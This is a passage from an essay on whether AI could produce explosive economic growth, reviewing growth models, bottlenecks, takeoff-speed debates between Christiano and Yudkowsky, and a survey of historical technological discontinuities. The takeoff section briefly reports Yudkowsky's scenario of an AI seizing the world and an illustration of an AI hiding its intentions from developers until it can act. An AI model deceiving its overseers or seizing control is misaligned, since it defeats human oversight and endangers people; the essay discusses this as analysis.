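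The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Even the fastest scenario in the March 2026 draft, at nearly 10%, would be far outside modern experience for a country as rich as the United States.

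### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chipmakers kept improving their chips at a steady pace only by spending enough to offset the fall. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems would not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

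He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims as highly contentious but worth serious consideration. He also cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. And test scores don't necessarily measure how much more people can produce, which is what matters for economic growth.

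As Thorstad acknowledges, defenders of explosive growth already include harder discovery in their models. Roodman replies that although chip research has become more expensive, the world can now spend more on it than ever before. If some inputs are fixed, the condition on γ determines whether harder discovery can stop growth from accelerating. With γ at 0.1, 1−φ would have to exceed 10, which means each doubling of technology would make the next about a thousand times as hard, compared with about nine times on current estimates. Without fixed inputs, diminishing returns to research only delay the acceleration, but the delay can be long. With 1−φ at 10, growth would take 73 years to rise from 10% to 30%.

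In a Foundation for American Innovation essay on the limits to explosive growth, the economist Samuel Hammond doubts that these estimates will last. He expects the return on research to fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it did, even a small fixed input would stop acceleration. He points to Qatar, where migrant workers are in such ample supply that each additional one adds very little. In that example, one input multiplies while others do not. The models have machines and buildings multiplying along with the workers, so Hammond's point depends on which inputs would stay fixed.

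Hammond also objects to treating the whole economy as one increasingly efficient firm. A pizzeria can use its profits to find better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and much of what it learned is useless for making them. In some newer growth models, a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so adding researchers doesn't necessarily make any one product improve faster. This could weaken the feedback considerably, but Kremer's comparison of isolated societies, in which the larger ones had faster technological change, suggests that the feedback still operated in the past.

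Hammond expects a large but temporary speed-up. He prefers the economist Thomas Philippon's account, in which productivity grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data, Philippon found only one lasting rise in that amount, around 1930, after electricity had spread widely. If AI raised the yearly gain to 10% of today's productivity, growth would start at 10% and fall to 5% after ten years, when productivity had doubled. Growth would slow in this way even if no input were fixed. But Philippon's data come from economies that could not buy additional workers, so they offer little evidence about economies that could.

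### Experiments, construction and politics

Benjamin Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely, because 25 years of it would make people about a thousand times richer, while Americans today are only about a hundred times richer than someone at the edge of starvation. He also rejects the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300% growth look just as plausible. He thinks history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepts that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient figures, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

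Jones's more practical objections concern speed. Science needs new facts as well as new theories, and an AI system that needs a bigger particle collider to test its ideas has to wait until one is built. If a drug took one year to design and four to test, instant design would shorten the project only from five years to four. With more money, laboratories could run many trials at once and make more discoveries each year, but each would still take four years. Slow experiments therefore limit how quickly one round of discoveries can fund the next, but they don't prevent growth from rising over several rounds.

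New technology also needs new equipment. Jones gives the example of replacing horses with aircraft, which required airports, supply chains and new skills. A technology a thousand times more productive than aircraft would presumably require even more rebuilding. Adding self-driving cars would not make journeys much faster, and congestion might make them slower.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a model in which investment takes time to become working machines, and report only a minor loss of growth from delays of a few years. But by their equations, an economy that would just meet their 30% threshold for explosive growth without delays grows by about 24% a year with an average delay of one year, and 19% with three. To reach 30% with a three-year delay, it would need to be able to grow by 57% without one. They also note that China has sustained growth of about 10% and once reached about 15%,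 so explosive growth would only have to double China's best rate. Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. It could copy what richer countries had already built, whereas an economy growing by 30% at the frontier would have to invent its new equipment as well as install it.

Davidson replied to Jones that very large gains might need little new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times average output per person. If AI brought everyone up to that level in 18 years, growth would average 30% a year. AI could give medical advice and teach without new factories, and could guide a less experienced plumber through a repair. Jones thought this changed the subject. Most countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or insecure property rights, and he saw no explanation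 of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly.

Davidson and Jones ended up closer than they started. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, and Jones agreed that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a sustained period of it. Jones later said in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that robots with human-level mental and physical abilities could produce "really rapid growth". In 2021 he had also doubted that machine learning was close to taking over general thinking. That doubt looks weaker now, but his argument about bottlenecks does not depend on it.

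Politics might slow this further. Jones expects doctors, lawyers, public-sector unions and the owners of obsolete equipment to resist being replaced. Davidson grants that such resistance could cause significant delays but thinks one permissive region would be enough to overcome them. If a region with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce half the world's output within 13 years, which would give other governments strong reasons to follow.

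Erdil and Besiroglu also cite Britain's bans, from the 1780s to the 1840s, on exporting industrial machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was trying to keep technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, whereas rules that require a human doctor or judge would restrict use at home, where enforcement is easier. Still, preventing faster growth for long would require nearly every large economy to keep such rules.

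People may keep some jobs because customers prefer a human to a machine. Coffee machines work well, yet people still pay baristas, and few parents would leave a toddler with a robot. Hammond notes that a barista in Washington earns about $17 an hour, several times the average wage in India, because rich customers can pay for human service. As machines make other things cheap, people spend more of their income on such services, and growth comes to depend on how fast those services improve. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as another case of incomplete automation. If customers insist on people for 5% to 10% of tasks and σ is about 0.7, output could still rise more than a thousandfold before growth slowed.

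The next table gives the chance Erdil and Besiroglu assign to each obstacle keeping growth below 30% throughout this century, assuming AI can replace people in most or all jobs. The last column gives each obstacle's likely effect.

| Obstacle | Chance of blocking explosive growth | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Delay |
| Fixed inputs, including slow construction | 10–33% | Delay or a cap; prevention if their share is high |
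| Some tasks much harder to automate | 10–33% | Delay |
| AI too unreliable to work without supervision | 10–33% | A cap until developers fix it |
| Errors in measuring output | 10–33% | None on actual production |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% | Delay; prevention only with fixed inputs |
| Preference for human services | 1–10% | A cap |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | A cap |

They give no separate weight to slow experiments, although these may be the hardest delay to remove by spending more money. Their treatment of physical limits is more convincing. If output could rise no higher than a thousand times its present level, the world would reach that ceiling in about 234 years at 3% annual growth and in about 26 years at 30%. Such a ceiling limits how long explosive growth can last, but it isn't a reason to think that explosive growth can't begin.

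If we take 20% and 5% as rough midpoints for the obstacles' probabilities and treat the eight obstacles as independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is about 28%. Erdil and Besiroglu put explosive growth at about as likely as not, partly because they expect the obstacles to be correlated. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will help people get around several obstacles at once. If it is less useful than the models assume, investors will build less and governments will find it easier to restrict it. This expectation is reasonable, but no data directly support it, and it accounts for much of the difference between 28% and even odds.

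### What GDP might miss

GDP measures what people pay for, adjusted for changes in prices. When something becomes very cheap, it counts for less in the total, so further improvements hardly raise measured growth. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, even though farming has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a few percent. People who already have plenty of corn gain little from more of it, so this is not a mistake in the statistics.

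Statisticians mismeasure growth when they are slow to include new products or misjudge improvements in quality. Both problems could get worse under advanced AI. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth would probably come from new and better goods instead of larger quantities. Free services are also hard to count. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. They doubt that statistical agencies would overlook a change large enough to make the economy grow ten times as fast.

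Hammond's examples are harder to dismiss because they concern what GDP means. If people could live in virtual worlds where a mansion and a thousand cars cost only the electricity to run them, they might buy far fewer physical goods. Measured output could then fall while many people felt richer. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that energy use, chip production or military power could grow explosively even if GWP did not. If GWP grew slowly, a forecast of 30% GWP growth would still be wrong, but AI could have changed a lot.

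## Would explosive growth from AI be a return to the old pattern or a break with it?

If AI raised world growth to 30% a year, the boom could resemble the past in one way without resembling it in others. It might have the same cause as the old acceleration. Growth might respond to output as it once did. Or output might return to the path it would have followed if the acceleration had never stopped. People who call explosive growth a "return" do not always mean all three.

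### The loop, the acceleration and the curve

Before the demographic transition, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The transition broke this loop, and AI workers would restore it. They would do so almost by definition, since an AI worker is a system that can do research and whose numbers can be increased by spending money.

Weaker AI that only helps researchers would not restore the old feedback, which needs research to keep speeding up as spending rises. In a comment under *1960*, Scott Alexander distinguishes such tools from a supply of research that money can expand without limit. If one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, adding a second won't triple it, so the tool speeds up research only once.

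Restoring the loop might not make growth accelerate. If land and other fixed inputs account for enough of production, growth fades even though output still funds researchers. Growth can also accelerate without the loop, as it would if machines did all the production while people did all the research. So whether growth accelerates is a separate question from whether the loop is restored. Growth accelerates if the growth rate g rises with output y, which means that B is above zero in the formula g = s · y^B.

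A return to the same curve is a much stricter requirement, because s and B must both have their old values. Roodman's fit then implies growth of 6.5% for an economy the size of 2019's, more than twice the actual rate. If AI restored B to 0.55 today, with growth starting from 3%, growth would reach 30% in about 55 years, around 2081, whereas the old curve reaches it around 2041. The economy would accelerate as it used to, but with s less than half as large. Davidson made a similar correction, starting from recent growth of about 3.5%, and also found a delay of about 40 years. Going by the growth record alone, he trusts the corrected forecast more than Roodman's. Explosive growth by the 2040s would therefore require more than the old acceleration restarting from the present rate.

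AI could also push growth above the old curve. On that curve, growth is about 12% when the economy is three times its 2019 size and 30% when it is sixteen times. If growth reached 30% at only three times the 2019 size, it would be more than twice as fast as the curve implies. Nothing in the feedback pulls output back to the old path, so landing on it would be a coincidence. AI Impacts found that extrapolations from dates between 1300 and 1950 reach infinity in the later twentieth century, so by those fits the old path has already ended.

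Garfinkel's main criticism is of the acceleration, since he doubts that growth was rising before modern times, but it also bears on the loop. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he concludes, from what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, that Kremer's model probably overstates how much premodern growth came from innovation. If he is right, the loop that AI closed would be far stronger than the one that broke, and calling it a "return" would overstate the similarity. The AI loop could still work, because its effect depends on what AI workers can do, not on what drove growth in 3000 BCE.

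### Too fast for one baseline, too slow for another

Growth of 30% would be a break with the baseline of steady exponential growth, at ten times its rate. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that human population growth is the ultimate cause of the steady growth, so he expects growth in income per person to slow as population growth does, which would make the break even larger. But the same theory predicts explosive growth once capital can replace workers. The baseline is therefore best read as a forecast for a world without AI workers, and it provides little evidence about growth in a world with them.

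Measured against a single hyperbolic curve, 30% growth is roughly on schedule. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. On this baseline, another forty years of 3% growth would be surprising. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* objected that growth has already departed from the curve, since world output has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%. Earlier in history, three doublings had nearly always raised the growth rate. The slowdown looks more serious when measured in doublings than in years, because sixty years is a tiny part of the ten millennia since farming began, but three doublings are a fair share of the fifteen or so in that time. The objection is strong evidence that the feedback behind the earlier acceleration stopped, but weaker evidence about what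 would happen if something restarted it.

Growth of 30% a year would be too slow to fit Hanson's pattern of growth modes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he calculates that the switch to farming made growth about 250 times as fast and the switch to industry about 60 times. At 30% growth, output doubles every two years and eight months, which is less than a sixfold speed-up from doubling every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a next doubling time of between three months and three weeks (Hanson's article gives a month to a week). If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expects output to be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal, and to grow perhaps a millionfold in the two years after that. The economy would pass through 30% growth on the way up, but staying there for decades would break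 the pattern of modes almost as badly as it would break the pattern of steady growth.

Hanson's proposed cause also differs from Davidson's. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months, but people multiply slowly and extra machines are useless without workers, so the economy has to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could also make workers, then under standard growth theory, output could double every month or so, even without further innovation. This growth would not be a return in any of the three senses, because the feedback would run from capital to labor without passing through ideas, and growth would settle at a new, constant rate.

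Hanson also warns against reasoning from feedback loops in general. Denser cities, for example, produce more innovation, which makes taller buildings possible, which makes cities denser. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there must be millions of such loops, yet Hanson counts only about five great accelerations since the beginning of the universe, so unlocking a loop usually changes very little. This is a good reason to distrust a loop that somebody has merely imagined. It is a weaker objection to the loop between output and researchers, if Kremer was right that this loop drove growth for thousands of years.

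### Total output, output per person and the richest countries

Most of the old acceleration was in population. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about fifteen and a half times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Population growth accounts for nearly eleven of those doublings, and growth in income per person, almost all of it recent, accounts for the rest.

Explosive growth driven by AI would be the reverse, because nearly all of it would be growth in output per person. The human population now grows by less than 1% a year, so if world output grew by 30%, output per person would grow by about 29%. Between 1950 and 1970, when total output grew faster than in any other period of Roodman's series, it grew by 4.9% a year and population by nearly 2%, which left about 3% per person. Growth of 30% would therefore be about six times the highest past rate for total output but nearly ten times the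 highest for output per person. In the richest countries, where income per person grows by about 2% a year, growth would be nearly fifteen times as fast as it is now.

Americans produce roughly four times as much as the average person in the world, so if every other country caught up with the United States while US output stayed the same, world output would rise about fourfold. At 30% a year, that would take a little over five years. For world output to keep growing that fast afterward, the most advanced economies would have to grow explosively too.

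The length of the interruption also depends on the measure. It has lasted less than sixty years for total output but more than a century for income per person in the richest countries. Davidson notes that growth was less steady in England and Western Europe than in the United States, the usual example of steady growth, and that income per person in all these places did accelerate over the longer run. The richest countries therefore have an earlier acceleration to return to, but it consists of one rise over two or three centuries, which fits a one-off transition about as well as a feedback loop. The case for calling explosive growth a return is therefore strongest for total output and weakest for income per person in the richest countries.

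Part of this contrast arises because statisticians count only humans when they calculate output per person. If they counted AI workers too, the figure might hardly rise, because the extra output would go into making more workers, much as extra output on a medieval farm went into raising more people.

### What would be new on any reading

The researchers would be AIs instead of people. In the old loop, a good harvest supported more children, but they took about twenty years to become adults who might invent something, and each had to learn everything from the beginning. Developers could copy a fully trained AI worker, so in Hanson's view educating another one would cost no more than a software update.

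This removes a limit that would have kept growth under the old loop well below 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider about 3% a year the fastest population growth that human reproduction can sustain. If the demographic transition had never happened and the population had kept growing at that rate, technological progress would have settled at 3% divided by d, the measure of how quickly discovery gets harder. With Kremer's value of 0.6 for d, technology would improve by 5% a year and output would grow by about 8%. With the value of 3.1 that Davidson takes from more recent research, technology would improve by 1% and output would grow by about 4%. Falling birth rates ended the acceleration early, but in these models human population growth could never have produced explosive economic growth. AI workers could bring back the old feedback, but 30% growth would depend on how they differ from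 people.

No whole economy has sustained such a rate either, not even China during its fastest catch-up growth. Davidson replies that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. These examples show that complex things can grow quickly, but both draw on something larger. A business hires workers and buys equipment from the economy around it, and bacteria consume food they did not have to produce. The world economy has to make nearly all its own inputs. Factory-made AI workers would partly answer this objection, since they would be one of those inputs.

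### How suddenly growth might rise

People who agree that AI will eventually transform the economy still disagree about how economic output would change just before that happens. The transformation is usually called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one.

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output. The reason to expect a slow takeoff is that people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a valuable thing earlier, and that version is usually valuable too. AI systems somewhat weaker than the most powerful ones should therefore raise output a great deal before the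 most powerful ones arrive.

The old acceleration would pass this test easily. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^B years, which exceeds four only if B is above 2, and Roodman estimates B at 0.55. The actual record is less smooth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many, both around the spread of early farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, for example, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. Both cases rest on the least reliable figures in the series, so they show only that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense may have a precedent.

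Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI will overtake humanity abruptly, expects no warning in economic output. In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he objects to Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3% to 3,000%. In his main forecast, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI system kills everyone within seconds and converts the world to its own purposes. That forecast includes no year of 30% growth, and none of 3,000% growth unless the machines' later activities are counted as output.

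Yudkowsky argues that technical progress can be gradual while its effects are sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. An AI system that could hide 95% of its intentions from its developers would have reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide them completely might act. Regulation can also keep the benefits of useful systems from appearing in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains almost nothing if approval takes most of the time.

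Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about whether weaker AI systems will be useful. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of a human's brain machinery but almost none of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, while AI companies work hard to make each system as useful as they can. He seems right about the companies' incentives, but a system can be useful long before laws and habits allow people to use it widely. Yudkowsky's examples show that powerful AI could arrive without much growth beforehand, but not that this is likely.

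### Explosive growth without a jump

Growth can become explosive within a few years without any sudden jump. Suppose that an automated sector produces 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, the next seven years look like this.

| Year | Automated output at start | Other output at start | Automated share of total | Growth of total output during the year |
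|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 102 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 105 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 8 | 108 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 16 | 111 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 32 | 115 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 64 | 118 | 35% | 37% |

Each sector grows at its own constant rate, so total growth rises only because the faster sector becomes a larger share of the economy. Christiano described the same process in his comments on Garfinkel's work. He said that once a sector that doubles every year or two makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and about 10 a year or two later.

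The example is gradual, but it does not continue the old acceleration, because the growth rate rises more than ninefold while output less than doubles. On Roodman's curve, output would have to grow nearly sixtyfold for the growth rate to rise that much. The example also assumes that automated output adds to the rest, and that the automated sector can still double when it is a third of the economy. If the sector's products lost value as they became abundant, total growth would rise more slowly.

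The economy in the table passes Christiano's test. Output doubles between the start of the fourth year and the end of the seventh, and it can never quite double in one year, because total output cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing part. The result changes if that part grows faster, as in the next table, where everything else again grows by 3%.

| Automated output multiplies each year by | Its share of the total when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
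|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never begins | – | slow |
| 3 | 49% | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 | 33% | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3-fold | fast |

The dividing line is a little above tripling. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano reached nearly the same figure and thought that AI's output might already be growing faster than that, from a very small base. The post argues that AI might have little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy, even if the technology develops slowly. Christiano partly agreed, and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was now on cases close to the line, and he thought much more abrupt changes were less likely than he had before. He still expected a slower takeoff than the simple sum implies if people and AI systems produce more together than separately,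 because AI would then raise output earlier, while people still did much of the work. One reply called this effect small enough to ignore in practice.

In every row of the second table, both sectors grow at constant rates, even in the rows that fail the test. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't require a discontinuity, a jump far above what the earlier trend would predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away. Progress in Davidson's later model of AI is also continuous but steep, taking about three years to go from AI that can do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

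Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain, and leaves the choice of trend to judgment. In the seventh year of the example, total output grows by as much as it would in nearly eleven years at 3%. That is a large departure from the earlier trend in total output, but the automated sector is doubling for the seventh time in a row. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the Industrial Revolution can likewise look either like part of one continuous trend or, on a scale of millennia, like a sudden explosion.

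Claims of explosive growth and claims of a discontinuity therefore need different evidence. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on what an AI worker costs, how much of the economy's work it can do and which inputs remain fixed, whereas a discontinuity depends on whether a specified measure of AI has departed from its earlier trend or is likely to. A sudden leap in drug design would be a discontinuity, but it would add little to growth if trials still took four years. An automated industry that doubled every year, as its earlier trend predicted, could make growth explosive without a discontinuity.

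## Do rare discontinuities count against one from AI?

A skeptic can doubt explosive growth without examining any model of AI workers. People often forecast that the near future will be radically unlike the past, and most such forecasts fail, so a new one needs strong evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this a reasonable first reaction and says it was also his own. He suggests that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look improbable. If a founder predicts that her startup will be the next Google, listeners think of the huge number of startups that never came close. They therefore start with a low prior, and the founder has to explain what makes her company different.

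Thorstad applies this standard to the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favor it, isn't enough. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior, which makes the principle little more than arithmetic. The real disagreement is about whether the prior should be low, and Thorstad thinks it should be because the growth rates are so unusual. He criticizes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months. GWP growing at 30% a year would take 26 years to rise that much, so a forecast of explosive economic growth needs less evidence than Bostrom's, though still a good deal.

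Thorstad's historical example is world population, whose growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. Anyone who projected the acceleration forward made a large mistake. But someone in 1700 who expected population to keep growing by 0.2% a year would have made one too. At that rate, population would have roughly doubled by now, but it has grown more than tenfold.

### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends to find out how often technologies improve abruptly. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

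The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break with a well-established trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, but only 12 had one that was both large and clear. Ten events produced all of the large, clear jumps.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
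|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
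| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that trends averaged about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have a 7% chance of such a jump by 2100. These jumps made up about 14% of the progress in the data.

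The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are not base rates for technology in general. They even offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. Because this selection raises the rate, AI Impacts treats the rate as a loose upper bound. Some of the older data lowers it. Most of the jumps came after 1800, but a few series go back thousands of years with very few observations. When the researchers pooled all the years of all the trends instead of averaging the trends, the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.02% a year. Grace came away thinking that large jumps were more common than she had supposed, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

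The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher expects the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The table's figure of 400 years is based on an exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve Brunel's ship was only 11 or 13 years early. It never filled its cargo holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. This hyperbolic trend ended with an extravagant failure and a long pause, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating GWP to infinity.

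### Is a jump in one technology like a change in world growth?

Most of the trends that jumped measured a single feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge. The 16 trends like this averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Engineers can often improve one feature dramatically by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. GWP includes the losses as well as the gains, so such trade-offs are much less likely to make it jump. Few of the trends covered whole industries or societies, so the survey offers little direct evidence about how often such broad measures jump.

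Explosive growth would be a change in the growth rate, and the survey's evidence on rate changes is more favorable to those who expect it. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The annual rise in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7, and the annual gain in the air speed record went from 16 miles per hour to 129. These increases, about fourteenfold and eightfold, are similar in size to a rise in GWP growth from 3% to 30%. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking. A single technology can also attract money and skilled people from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole cannot do.

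The closest precedents for a change in world growth are the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, with the arrival of humans as a possible third. Even these are hard to classify as discontinuities. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano said that only farming had an obvious reason to change growth abruptly. Total food was what people found plus what they grew, so growth could change quickly once farming supplied a large share. For later changes, he thought people had "way too many stories" to single out one cause. These two or three cases show that world growth can rise many times over, but they are too few to establish how often.

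Grace points out that a threshold can turn steady progress into a sudden jump, as it did with the first nonstop transatlantic flight. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later, but it couldn't fly far. Airplanes gained speed and range year by year, and when one crossed the Atlantic without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace adds that someone who followed the trends in speed and range separately might have seen the jump coming. The tasks that AI cannot yet do might act as a similar threshold for output. If so, a smooth record of GWP would be poor evidence that AI will have little effect on it.

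### Nuclear weapons or semiconductors?

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky over how abruptly AI will change the world comes from their choice of precedents. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else", whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano asked for another technology whose effects had been so sudden, and Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' airplane. Christiano replied that airplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that by then aviation was a growing industry whose progress people could follow.

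Yudkowsky also argued that a determined enough analyst could make even the atomic bomb look ordinary by measuring destruction against the whole industry's spending instead of per bomb. The AI Impacts survey supports him on this point. It found that the bomb brought some 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight but no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its cost figures were weak. Christiano still considered the bomb an extreme case. He noted that it took years of work and tens of billions of dollars in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought a jump of that size was possible because one government could afford an enormous bet.

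The two also disagreed about Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano first estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about six years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after changing how he converted playing strength into years. AI Impacts starts counting discontinuities at ten years, so the choice between two reasonable conversions could decide whether AlphaZero counted as one. Christiano thought progress was rapid because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before.

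As Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued their discussion, others asked whether bridges and ships were relevant to AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could do scientific reasoning as well as a person on modest hardware. He said that such an algorithm either exists or doesn't, and the history of steamships cannot change that. Yudkowsky called the exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis". He compared it to using the heights at which animals fly to estimate, at the dawn of human evolution, the chance that a species would leave the atmosphere.

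Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, offered a narrower defense of the survey. In her view, it concerned how often one clever innovation puts somebody far ahead of everyone else when people put a lot of resources into improving something, and AI companies now spend enough to make the comparison sensible. But the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, regardless of how hard people were trying to improve them, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. Christiano's claim that jumps are rare in large, competitive industries is plausible, but the survey did not test it directly.

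The researcher Carl Shulman said that economic growth could accelerate hyperbolically without a sudden breakthrough, because AI would help improve AI hardware and software. He called a massive algorithmic leap at the same time a "separate, additional miracle" that deserved a large penalty in probability. The rarity of sudden jumps in past technology is therefore much stronger evidence against a forecast that depends on such a breakthrough than against one in which AI workers multiply and improve year by year until growth passes 30%.

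### Are we living at an exceptional time?

Some skeptics find it suspicious that the decisive moment in history would fall within their own lifetimes. MacAskill (2020) develops this suspicion into an argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive in human history. MacAskill wanted to know whether people trying to do good should spend their money now or invest it for later generations, so he measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time.

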